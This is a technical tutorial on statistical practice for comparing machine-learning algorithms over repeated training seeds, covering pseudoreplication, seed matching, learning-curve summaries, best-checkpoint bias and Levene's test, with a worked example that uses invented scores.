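# Comparing learning algorithms over repeated random seeds: variance tests, ANOVA and pairwise procedures

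## Training runs, random seeds and the logic of a significance test

A learning algorithm turns data or experience into a trained model, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network in many small steps. Researchers compare algorithms by using each one to train a model on the same task and scoring the models. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the score is typically the total reward per episode (one complete attempt at the task). In other areas, the score may be accuracy on a test set or the quality of generated images.

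Nearly all of these algorithms make random choices during training, so training the same algorithm twice on the same task produces two models, each with its own score. Each algorithm therefore has a distribution of scores. The claim that algorithm A beats algorithm B compares two distributions, usually based on only a handful of scores sampled from each.

The random choices come from a pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose entire output is determined by one starting number, the seed. The seed used for training is called the training seed. A run is one complete training of an algorithm from one training seed, and a group is all the runs of one algorithm on one task.

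### What a seed fixes

The training seed controls different things in different programs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents to fetch objects in a grid world, and the seed set the initial weights, the order of the training maps, and the random numbers used to choose exploratory actions. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) sort the causes of variation into nature and nurture. Agents start with different random weights (nature), and then each one sees a different stream of data (nurture), partly because the environment is random and partly because the agent's own actions affect what it sees next. For example, an agent that happens to reach the goal early learns from different experience than one that does not.

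Outside reinforcement learning, the sources of randomness are slightly different. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the initial weights, the shuffling of the training data, the random alteration of training examples and tiny inconsistencies in the arithmetic of graphics processors. Setting a seed does not control the last of these. A programmer can only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15 per cent in the software library tested there.

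The seed controls fewer sources of variation when a model is pretrained, so the same number of seeds can capture quite different amounts of variation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot controllers. The seed set the initial weights of the two controllers trained from scratch, but it affected only sampling order and noise for the two pretrained ones. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three training seeds for a language-model agent, but all three runs began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so their spread reflects only the reinforcement-learning stage.

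The sources of variation between training runs do not add up as independent sources would. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, with lower scores being better. The standard deviation between runs was 0.438 with everything random, 0.336 when only the noise injected by the training loss varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. Independent contributions of that size would combine to about 0.50, more than the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a stronger overlap in a 300-million-parameter language model, where the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 with both seeds varying, 0.0076 with only the initial weights varying, and 0.0072 with only the data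 order varying. Each figure rests on five models, which is too few to rank the sources but enough to suggest that fixing one of them reduces the variation only slightly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) likewise found that when image classifiers are trained for long enough, any single source produces the full spread.

This is probably because training amplifies small early differences, though the effect has limits. When Dufour and colleagues retrained one generator 24 times with every seed fixed, the processors' arithmetic alone made the final weights differ by 5 to 6 per cent of their size, but the FID scores spread by only 0.047, about a tenth of the usual amount. Reveron-Fonseca repeated a seed on a laptop processor and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Either way, repeating a seed checks the software but adds almost no evidence about the algorithm.

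### The terms of a significance test

Suppose a group has $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The mean $\bar{x}$ is their sum divided by $n$, and it estimates the average score the algorithm would reach over endlessly many seeds. The variance measures how widely the runs scatter around the mean:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 .$$

The standard deviation $s$, the square root of the variance, is in the same units as the scores. The standard error of the mean, $s/\sqrt{n}$, is the typical distance between the mean of $n$ runs and the long-run average. People often confuse the two, and a shaded band on a learning curve may show either. More runs shrink the standard error toward zero but, as Patterson and colleagues point out, only bring the standard deviation closer to its true value.

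A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the algorithms have equal true means. The researcher computes a statistic from the data, such as $t$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard error of that difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen beforehand, by convention 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant.

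A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. When the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive in 5 per cent of comparisons where the algorithms do not differ. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size, and it rises with the number of runs. The probability that a given claim is wrong also depends on how often the algorithms being compared really differ, so it is not the same as the p-value. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, on sensible assumptions, as many as 26 per cent of findings at p = 0.05 are errors.

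### One algorithm that looked like two

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a 2018 paper by Henderson, Islam and colleagues, became the standard warning about small numbers of runs. They trained one algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run, changing only the random seed. They then split the ten runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a two-sample t-test gave t = 9.09 and p = 0.0016. At the time, papers often reported averages over fewer than five runs.

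The picture is more persuasive than the test. A t of 9.09 from ten scores would correspond to a p-value well below 0.0001, but the published t and p-value are averages of tests "across entire training distribution", meaning along the learning curves, where neighbouring points are far from independent. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look far apart by chance. The demonstration therefore shows that five-run averages can mislead badly, but it does not measure how often they do.

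The same year, the Flowers Team, a French research group, gave a cleaner example. It ran the same Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient code in two sets of five seeds on the same HalfCheetah task and compared the sets as if they were different algorithms. Each run's score was its average reward over the last hundred evaluation episodes. A t-test gave p = 0.031, and a 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward. Both methods therefore rejected a null hypothesis that was true by construction, and the results looked like ordinary evidence of a real difference. One false positive doesn't show that either method is faulty, because even a perfect test at the 0.05 level would produce one in every twenty such comparisons on average.

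Adding a third algorithm makes accidents likelier. Algorithms A, B and C form three pairs. If all three have the same true mean and the three tests are independent, the probability that none of them yields a false positive is $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, which leaves

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14 .$$

This probability of at least one false positive in a stated set of tests is the family-wise error rate. The figure of 14 per cent is approximate because real pairwise tests share groups. Comparing A with B and A with C uses A's runs twice, so an unlucky set of seeds for A affects both tests. With equal variances and many runs per group, the overlap lowers the rate to about 12 per cent, and the rate cannot exceed 15 per cent under any pattern of dependence. With five algorithms there are ten pairs, and the same rough calculation gives 40 per cent. Patterson and colleagues mention the simplest remedy,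 the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and therefore requires more runs. They also suggest comparing fewer algorithms, which takes less computation.

### The run is the observation

All of these formulas depend on $n$, the number of independent observations, and miscounting it is the easiest way to get a wrong answer. If five training runs each produce an agent that plays twenty evaluation episodes, there are a hundred episode scores but only five observations. The twenty episodes from one run share the same trained policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, so if that seed happened to produce a poor policy, all twenty scores are affected.

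Entering a hundred into the formula is pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as counting non-independent observations as if they were independent. Its example is a network experiment that records a million packets from one run with one seed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same rule to language models, where 200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds.

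A formula with two levels of variance makes the cost visible. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ be the variance of true performance between runs, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ the variance between episodes of a single trained agent. The mean over $n$ runs with $m$ episodes each then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm} .$$

More episodes shrink only the second term. However large $m$ becomes, $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/n$ stays where it was.

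Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between runs and 20 between episodes. With five runs of twenty episodes, the variance of the mean score is 100/5 + 400/100 = 24, so its standard error is 4.9. Using ten times as many episodes per run would reduce the standard error to 4.5, while adding five more runs of twenty episodes would reduce it to 3.5. Someone who treated the original hundred episodes as independent observations would calculate a standard error of about 2.2, less than half the true value, and would find a significant difference between two identical algorithms nearly 40 per cent of the time.

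Averaging each run's episodes into one score and computing $s$ from the five scores solves the problem. Episode noise needs no separate allowance, because the scatter of the run scores already includes it.

In one panel of 25 image generators, each sampled ten times, Dufour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.438 between trained models and 0.137 between samplings of the same model. Sampling ten times as much from a single model would reduce the smaller figure by a factor of about 3.2 but would not change the larger one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, reports that the variation from training is roughly twice the error bar that evaluations usually quote. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that calculations of how many seeds a claim needs should use only the standard deviation between independent runs, not the spread across prompts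 within one evaluation.

Evaluation noise is sometimes a bigger problem than variation between runs. In the robot study, one trained controller succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and, six days later, in 2 of 10. Reveron-Fonseca separated the two sources of variation by replaying every saved agent three times with new random numbers. For the success rate at the end of training, most of the variation lay between runs, and averaging three replays lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36. But for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, evaluation noise made up 76 per cent of the variance. The replays reversed that verdict for 8 of 30 runs, and using three replays lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. Extra episodes can therefore be well worth running when each run's score is crude, although they do not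 increase the number of observations.

### Independent, matched and overlapping seeds

Papers use the word "seed" for several things that require different analyses. An evaluation seed changes only the test episodes, or the images sampled from a finished model, so a result averaged over ten evaluation seeds of one trained model has $n = 1$. Independent training seeds, with a fresh list for each algorithm, give independent groups, as the ordinary tests for separate groups assume.

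Matched seeds are training seeds that several algorithms share: run 1 of A and run 1 of B both start from seed 1, and so on. The hope is that a seed which makes the task hard for A makes it hard for B as well, so that the difficulty cancels in the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, states the gain exactly. For $n$ seeds, and scores $X_A$ and $X_B$ from the same seed,

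$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{matched}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(X_A, X_B) .$$

Matching runs by seed does not improve precision if their results are uncorrelated, and it reduces precision if the correlation is negative. Sharma used matching in an economic simulator to compare a learned tax policy with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the matched analysis gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the effect. An analysis of the same 44 runs that ignored the matching gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

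Those two policies were very similar, however, and two different learning algorithms may have much less in common. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory on the same 30 seeds, and their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The published interval for the matched difference implies a value very close to that, so matching by seed appears to have removed almost no variance in this experiment.

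Giving two agents the same seed does not guarantee that they share the same randomness, either. Patterson and colleagues describe a program with a single global seed and two networks of different sizes. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, which leaves the generator in a different state when the program draws the environment's starting position. Two agents that both use seed 0 therefore start in different places. Giving the environment its own generator fixes this. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the same 50 seeds for all its variants and a separate random stream for the initial weights of those with neural networks. When the matching works, the two scores from one seed are no longer independent, so the right analysis is a test on the differences within each seed.

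Overlapping seeds are a harder case. In many studies a "seed" redraws the division of one fixed data set into a training part and a test part. Two such seeds share many of the same examples, so their results are correlated. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the consequence in a conference paper that they later expanded into a journal article (2003). Let $d_1, \dots, d_J$ be the differences between two algorithms over $J$ splits, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

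$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right),$$

which does not go to zero as $J$ grows. Meanwhile the sample variance $s^2$ comes out too small, at $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ on average, because whatever the splits have in common does not show up as scatter. Putting the two facts together gives the corrected estimate

$$V_{\text{corrected}} = \left(c + \frac{1}{J}\right) s^2, \qquad \text{where } c = \rho/(1-\rho).$$

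But $\rho$ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with a "naive surrogate", the share of the data used for testing, so that $\rho/(1-\rho)$ becomes the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. This may be too high or too low in a given case. In their simulations on repeated samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition data set, the corrected test rejected true null hypotheses at about the nominal rate of 10 per cent or slightly less often, while the uncorrected test rejected them far too often.

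Fuchs and Kreiss (2026) apply the correction in *Beyond Differences*, which compares methods for estimating treatment effects as ratios, such as how many times likelier a customer is to buy after receiving an email. On real data they run 30 seeds, each with a new split of 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. When they train on the full 80 per cent, they set $\rho/(1-\rho)$ to 20/80 = 0.25. The multiplier of $s^2$ is then 1/30 + 0.25 ≈ 0.283 instead of 1/30 ≈ 0.033, which makes the standard error almost three times what the uncorrected formula gives. Adding more seeds could never bring it below $s/2$. For larger data sets, where they train on only a portion of the data, they estimate $\rho$ from the actual overlap. On synthetic data every seed draws a new sample, so $\rho = 0$ and the ordinary paired t-test applies.

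The correction applies when seeds redraw the data. Runs that use one fixed training and test set and differ only in initial weights, data order or exploration are independent given that data, so they do not need the correction. However, they support claims only about that data. Fuchs and Kreiss found that the draw of the test set accounted for a median of 88 per cent of the variance in their ranking measure, so a larger test set would have been more informative than additional seeds.

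## Overall performance and late-training performance

Researchers usually evaluate a model at regular intervals during training, and the scores plotted against training time form a learning curve. The tests that compare algorithms take one number per run, so researchers must first reduce each curve to a single score. The method they use can change which algorithm ranks first.

### Two averages of one curve

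Suppose a run has $T$ evenly spaced evaluations, $y(1), y(2), \dots, y(T)$. Overall performance is the mean of all of them:

$$\bar{y}_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y(t).$$

Late-training performance is the mean of the last $m$, where $m$ is much smaller than $T$:

$$\bar{y}_{\text{late}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} y(t).$$

Many papers report the area under the learning curve instead of the overall mean. When evaluations are evenly spaced and runs are of equal length, the area is the overall mean multiplied by a constant.

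Overall performance measures how well a system does while it is learning. This matters when the system learns after it is deployed, as with a heating controller that adapts in an occupied building, where every bad decision affects the occupants. Late-training performance measures how good the resulting system is, and is the natural choice when training takes place in a simulator and only the finished model is used.

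Patterson and colleagues use the average over the whole curve, which they call the return rate, when the reward collected during learning is the goal. In one example, an agent learns to cross a small maze. By the end it earns between 0.84 and 0.86 per episode, close to the best possible, but its return rate is 0.827 because it spent part of the run wandering and earning almost nothing.

Patterson and colleagues also recommend measuring training time in steps rather than episodes. One agent might spend 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze, while another reaches the goal by chance after 100. On a plot with one point per episode, the first agent seems to have learned the maze by its second episode, although it has used a hundred times as much experience as the other. They therefore give every agent the same number of steps and assign to each step the return of the episode it belongs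 to.

There are also two ways to obtain $y(t)$. Online returns are the rewards the agent receives while it trains, so they reflect any reward lost through exploration. Offline returns come from separate test episodes that use the current policy and do not count towards training. An agent that explores heavily can have poor online returns even if its policy is excellent. The average of online returns measures how much reward the agent received while learning, whereas the average of offline returns measures the expected quality of the policy if training had stopped at a random moment. Learning curves of the two kinds look alike, so a paper has to state which it plots.

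### A worked example

The following scores are invented. Algorithms A, B and C each have six runs on one task, from independent training seeds. Each run has 100 evaluations. Overall performance is the average of all 100, and late-training performance is the average of the last five. A study of action noise in reinforcement learning used the same two averages. Scores are in points of reward and can exceed 100, and each list is sorted from lowest to highest.

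| Measure | Algorithm | Scores of the six runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | A | 57, 59, 60, 60, 61, 63 | 60 | 4 |
| Overall | B | 52, 54, 55, 55, 56, 58 | 55 | 4 |
| Overall | C | 46, 49, 50, 50, 51, 54 | 50 | 6.8 |
| Late | A | 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82 | 80 | 2 |
| Late | B | 83, 84, 85, 85, 86, 87 | 85 | 2 |
| Late | C | 70, 80, 88, 92, 100, 110 | 90 | 201.6 |

The order of the means reverses between overall and late-training performance. A is best overall and worst late, so it must do most of its learning early and then level off. C learns slowly and has the highest mean late in training, but its final performance varies widely across runs. Four of its runs finish above every run of A and B, and one finishes below every run of A.

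C's late variance is about a hundred times that of the other two algorithms, yet its overall variance is only 1.7 times theirs. The reason is the small weight of the late window. Five evaluations in a hundred carry 5 per cent of the overall score:

$$\bar{y}_{\text{overall}} = 0.95 \times (\text{mean of the first 95}) + 0.05 \times \bar{y}_{\text{late}} .$$

The 40-point difference between C's worst and best late scores therefore adds only 2 points to the difference between their overall scores. If all six runs of C had finished at exactly 90, no overall score would have changed by more than 1 point. Variance scales with the square of the weight, so the late window on its own contributes only $0.05^2 \times 201.6 \approx 0.5$ to C's overall variance of 6.8. Someone who looked only at the overall scores would have little reason to suspect that C is unreliable.

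The overall ranking also depends on when training stops. Suppose all three algorithms trained for another 100 evaluations and stayed at their late means. A's overall mean would be (60 + 80)/2 = 70, B's (55 + 85)/2 = 70, and C's (50 + 90)/2 = 70. The three would tie, and with any further training C would lead. A's ten-point lead over C therefore applies only to runs of the original length. Patterson and colleagues point out that a short experiment measures early learning, while a long one measures whether an agent reaches good performance and stays there. They suggest first training for longer than necessary to see where the curve levels off, then choosing the length that fits the question.

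An algorithm can also have a high overall score even if its performance later collapses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which proposed common standards for testing agents on Atari games, gives an example from Centipede. Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST reached a high score early and then lost most of it, while the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural-network method, peaked much lower but was more stable. Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST still looked much better by area under the curve. The paper proposes averaging the last $k$ training episodes instead, and its benchmark results give the average of the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Measuring late performance at several training lengths recovers much of the information about learning speed that a single late score leaves out.

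Some questions need a different summary. For an agent that lands a helicopter, Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting the worst result in the late phase, because an agent can have a good average and still crash. Learning speed could be measured as the number of steps an agent needs to reach a threshold of reasonable performance, and stability as the number of times it later falls below that threshold. An agent can cross the threshold by luck in one evaluation long before it has learned anything, so they suggest requiring, say, three consecutive results above it, though they admit that the number three has no theoretical basis.

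### The last evaluation and the best checkpoint

Many papers report a single evaluation from the end of training, which amounts to setting $m = 1$. That score depends heavily on exactly when training stopped. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, evaluated billion-parameter language models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy spanned 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Averaging over checkpoints made their predictions more reliable when they used small models to predict which training data would work best for larger ones.

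The late mean is the expected score of a checkpoint picked at random from the window. A drawback is that no single model has that score. A developer who will release the last checkpoint may reasonably care about that checkpoint's score, but should then measure it over enough test episodes to get a precise estimate.

Reporting the best checkpoint is more troublesome, because the maximum of several noisy measurements is biased upward. Suppose all $T$ checkpoints of a run are equally good, with true score $\mu$, and each evaluation adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the highest score is then

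$$\operatorname{E}\left[\max_t y(t)\right] = \mu + c_T\,\sigma ,$$

where $c_T$ is about 1.87 for 20 evaluations and 2.51 for 100. The bias is proportional to the noise, so it favours erratic algorithms. Take two algorithms that both have a true score of 80 throughout, with evaluation noise of 2 points for one and 10 for the other. The best of 100 evaluations would average about 85 for the steady algorithm and 105 for the noisy one. More runs would not help, since every run has the same bias. More frequent evaluation would make it worse.

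Neighbouring evaluations usually share some of their noise, which makes the real bias smaller than the formula predicts. The bias can still be large when each evaluation is imprecise. *What Broke & Why* describes choosing between checkpoints of a language model on 36 questions. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 16 points either way, which is wider than most of the differences between the checkpoints being compared. The evaluation still produces a clear ranking every time, but the top checkpoint is often first by chance.

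Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, measured the gap between the two kinds of score on household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. They trained most of their methods three times per task, evaluated about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 episodes each, and reported the mean of the last five. They then compared this with the score of each run's best checkpoint. Averaged over nine tasks, the best checkpoint scored higher by 5.5 points for Diffusion Policy, 6.1 for ACT, 8.7 for CQN-AS and 13.6 for DEAS. (The first two methods imitate human demonstrations, and the other two combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning.)

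Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. A true success rate of 60 per cent, measured on 100 episodes, has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score about 9 points too high if their errors were independent. The errors were probably not independent here, because on most tasks every checkpoint faced the same 100 starting arrangements. Some of the gap was also real decline. On closing a dishwasher, DEAS reached 97.0 per cent at its best checkpoints and ended at 27.2. On closing a drawer, where all four methods succeeded almost every time, scores varied little by chance and the gap was at most 0.2 points. Diffusion Policy's gap may be small partly because Zhang and colleagues evaluated it using a running average of its weights, which smooths out changes from one checkpoint to the next.

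The choice of measure also changed which method ranked first. On the plate-moving task, ACT beat Diffusion Policy by 70.0 to 67.3 per cent at the best checkpoint but lost by 60.1 to 61.7 per cent over the last five checkpoints. With three runs each, neither difference is good evidence that one method is better.

Scoring a run by its best checkpoint can also count a brief success as a lasting one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* studied language models trained on arithmetic with rewards assigned by coin toss. Of 96 runs that started from models late in their original training, 35 reached 50 per cent accuracy at a scheduled evaluation, but only 15 still met that threshold at the end. Reporting the best of several runs creates a similar problem. The study plots the highest final score among the available seeds, often four with correct rewards and eight with random ones, and notes that this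 maximum depends on the number of seeds. The maximum is evidence that a score is attainable, but it gives little information about how a typical run performs.

Developers sometimes keep only the best checkpoint, and then its score is the one they need. To avoid bias, they can choose the checkpoint on one set of evaluations and score it on another. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends a second, independent evaluation for this reason. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, chooses each method's checkpoint by its success on validation tasks and reports the score on a separate benchmark. The comparison is fair because every method follows the same rule, but an algorithm that later deteriorates is still scored at its earlier peak. The study therefore examines stability separately, using the full training curves.

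*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three accuracies: the best on the test set, the average over the last few epochs (passes through the training data), and the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on a validation set. The paper argues that the first two require access to the test set and so do not reflect how a developer would choose a model. This objection is serious for the best score, because the test set is used to choose the epoch. It is much weaker for a late average over a fixed window, which uses the test set only for measurement.

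### One number per run

The evaluations of one run are not independent, so they should not enter a test as separate samples. Each run is instead reduced to one number, which either summarises all hundred evaluations or averages the last five. Neighbouring evaluations test nearly the same weights, and a run that gets stuck early may stay behind for a long time. Averaging them therefore reduces the variance only a little, as with the overlapping data splits that Nadeau and Bengio studied. If every pair of the last five evaluations has a correlation of 0.9 across runs, the mean of the five has 92 per cent of the variance of a single evaluation, compared with 20 per cent if they were independent.

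Entering each run's last five evaluations separately would be pseudoreplication. The mean of Algorithm C's six late scores has a standard error of $14.2/\sqrt{6} = 5.8$. If each run scored the same in all five evaluations, entering all 30 values would reduce the standard error to 2.4 without adding any information.

Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and compared the spread between those runs with the spread among the last checkpoints of a single run. The two spreads were closely correlated, with $R^2$ (the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for) at 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. The late checkpoints of one run are therefore a guide to which benchmarks are noisy, and using them requires no extra runs. They cannot replace more runs when comparing algorithms, because two quantities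 can be correlated without being equal. For example, C's runs could each be flat at the end of training and still finish 40 points apart.

The same caution applies when several experiments share one list of seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* took 25 saved models from the pre-training of the language model OLMo-2 and 12 from its mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. It trained each model with random rewards under the same eight seeds, which produced 200 final scores for the first phase and 96 for the second. Because the runs shared seeds, the paper did not treat the scores as 296 independent observations. It averaged them within each phase and seed, then tested the eight differences between the paired averages.

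Models from mid-training finished 17.3 points higher on average, with p = 0.0078. The test flipped the signs of the eight differences in all 256 possible ways, so its smallest possible p-value was 2/256 = 0.0078, which means all eight differences had the same sign. Correcting for the twelve comparisons in the set raised the p-value to 0.094. These saved models were starting points for separate training runs, unlike the evaluations that make up a late average, but the reason for averaging is similar. In another part of the study, five seeds at each of three starting points likewise counted as five observations rather than fifteen.

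In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, only once per task. They pooled 50 episodes from each of its last five checkpoints. Because all 250 episodes come from a single run, they give π0.5 no error bar for variation between runs, even though it has the highest average score in their main comparison.

### Fixing the window in advance

There is no correct value of $m$. A short window makes the score depend on a few noisy evaluations, while a long one includes results from before the algorithm had finished learning. Patterson and colleagues mention the last 10 per cent of the curve as a way to measure where learning levels off. Zhang and colleagues use the last five of about 20 checkpoints, roughly the final fifth of training. The worked example uses the last 5 per cent. Any of these can be sensible if the curve has flattened, and they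 should then give similar results. If they disagree, the algorithms were probably still improving or had become unstable, which is worth reporting.

Choosing the window before seeing the results matters more. A researcher who tries four windows and reports the most favourable one has run four tests, which raises the risk of a false positive just as comparing several pairs of algorithms does. Choosing between overall and late performance after seeing the results also raises this risk. In the worked example, supporters of A and C could each truthfully report that their algorithm has the highest mean score, depending on which measure they chose. Zhang and colleagues say they prefer the last-five mean to the best checkpoint because it is chosen in advance.

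The plan should also specify the length of training. Averaging the last five evaluations does little to prevent bias if the researcher can stop training whenever the curves look good. DEAS on the dishwasher task would have had a far better late score if training had ended near its peak. The plan needs a rule for runs that crash before the late window begins, because leaving them out makes the algorithm that crashes most often look better than it is.

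Patterson and colleagues encourage looking at several measures during an exploratory phase, when the aim is to understand how an algorithm behaves, but they object to searching for a measure on which a favoured algorithm wins. They advise choosing the measure after exploring and then running the final comparison on additional or different tasks, so that the results that suggested the measure are not also the evidence for the claim. Researchers can also plan from the start to test both overall and late performance, provided that they correct for testing two outcomes. They should still publish the learning curves, ideally one for each run, because an average over runs can look smooth when every individual run is erratic.

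## Levene's test for unequal run-to-run variance

In the worked example, Algorithm C's variance is about a hundred times that of A and B late in training, but only 1.7 times theirs overall. Sample variances differ by chance even between equally consistent algorithms, so a gap of either size needs a test. The usual choice is Levene's test, which Howard Levene published in 1960. Its null hypothesis is that all groups have the same true run-to-run variance.

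### Comparing distances instead of scores

Levene's test replaces each run's score with its absolute distance from the centre of that algorithm's scores. The more an algorithm's scores vary between runs, the larger its average distance. A one-way ANOVA on these distances therefore tests whether the algorithms differ in spread.

Let $x_{ij}$ be the score of run $j$ in group $i$, and $c_i$ the centre of that group. There are $k$ groups with $n_i$ runs each and $N$ runs in all. The distances are $z_{ij} = |x_{ij} - c_i|$, with group means $\bar{z}_i$ and overall mean $\bar{z}$, and the test statistic is

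$$W = \frac{\sum_{i} n_i(\bar{z}_i - \bar{z})^2 / (k-1)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(z_{ij} - \bar{z}_i)^2 / (N-k)} .$$

The numerator measures how far apart the groups' average distances are, and the denominator measures how much the distances vary within groups. If the true variances are equal, $W$ approximately follows an F-distribution with $k-1$ and $N-k$ degrees of freedom, so large values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

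The F-distribution is only approximate here because distances are never negative, and so not normally distributed, and because all the distances in a group depend on the same estimated centre. In *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory*, Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2010) recount that Levene showed this dependence is slight, of order $1/n_i^2$, and checked by simulation that the approximation holds well at the 1 and 5 per cent thresholds.

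For the late scores, the centre of each group is its median: 80 for A, 85 for B and 90 for C. The distances from these medians are 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 for both A and B, and 20, 10, 2, 2, 10, 20 for C. The calculation for both measures follows.

| | Late scores | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, A | 1 | 1.33 |
| Mean distance, B | 1 | 1.33 |
| Mean distance, C | 10.67 | 1.67 |
| Sum of squares between groups | 373.8 | 0.44 |
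| Sum of squares within groups | 4 + 4 + 325.3 = 333.3 | 9.33 + 9.33 + 17.33 = 36.0 |
| F(2, 15) | (373.8/2) / (333.3/15) = 8.41 | (0.44/2) / (36.0/15) = 0.09 |
| p-value | 0.0036 | 0.91 |

With three groups, the p-value has the exact form $(1 + 2W/(N-3))^{-(N-3)/2}$, so readers can check these figures on a calculator. The test rejects equal variances for the late scores but not for the overall scores.

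Unequal group sizes complicate the test. If scores are normal, their expected distance from the group mean is $\sigma_i\sqrt{(2/\pi)(1 - 1/n_i)}$, which depends on the number of runs as well as the spread. A group of 5 runs would have an average distance about 8 per cent smaller than a group of 20 with the same true variance. Dividing each distance by $\sqrt{1 - 1/n_i}$ corrects this, but giving every algorithm the same number of runs is simpler.

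### The mean or the median as the centre

Levene measured distances from the group mean. In 1974 Morton Brown and Alan Forsythe studied a version that uses the median, which people now call the Brown–Forsythe test or just Levene's test. Every group in the worked example has a mean equal to its median, so both versions give the same result. The results differ when scores are skewed, as happens when most runs of an algorithm succeed and a few fail badly.

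The median is safer than the mean with skewed scores because a small error in estimating it has little effect on the average distance from it. Suppose the estimated centre is too high by a small amount $\delta$. Runs below it seem $\delta$ farther away and runs above it $\delta$ nearer, so the average distance changes by $\delta$ times the share of runs below minus the share above. At the median the two shares are equal. In an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, 63 per cent of values lie below the mean, so the average distance changes by $0.26\,\delta$. Each group's mean has its own error, and these errors make the groups' average distances differ by more than the denominator of $W$ allows for, which produces too many false positives.

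Simulations also support using the median version of Levene's test when data are skewed. Gaonkar and Beasley, in *Comparison of Tests for Heteroscedasticity in Between-Subjects ANOVA Models*, found that tests based on absolute distances from the mean produced too many false positives when errors were skewed. In *Statistical tests for homogeneity of variance for clinical trials and recommendations* (2023), the median version had the lowest false-positive rate of all the tests compared when three groups had skewed scores.

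Software packages use the name "Levene's test" for different calculations. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, uses the median by default. Its documentation recommends the median for skewed scores, the mean for symmetric scores with moderate tails, and a trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme scores) for heavy tails. R's car package also defaults to the median, according to its page *leveneTest function*. In the commercial package SAS, the default Levene test uses squared distances from the mean, and the Brown–Forsythe version is a separate option, according to SAS's *The GLM Procedure*.

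For C's late scores, the default in SciPy and R gives p = 0.0036, while the squared distances give F(2, 15) = 4.86 and p = 0.024. Squaring makes C's two extreme runs dominate its group, which raises the variation within the group faster than it raises the group's average. Readers cannot reproduce the result if a paper reports only "Levene's test" without saying which distance it used.

### Bartlett's test, Hartley's ratio and the F-test

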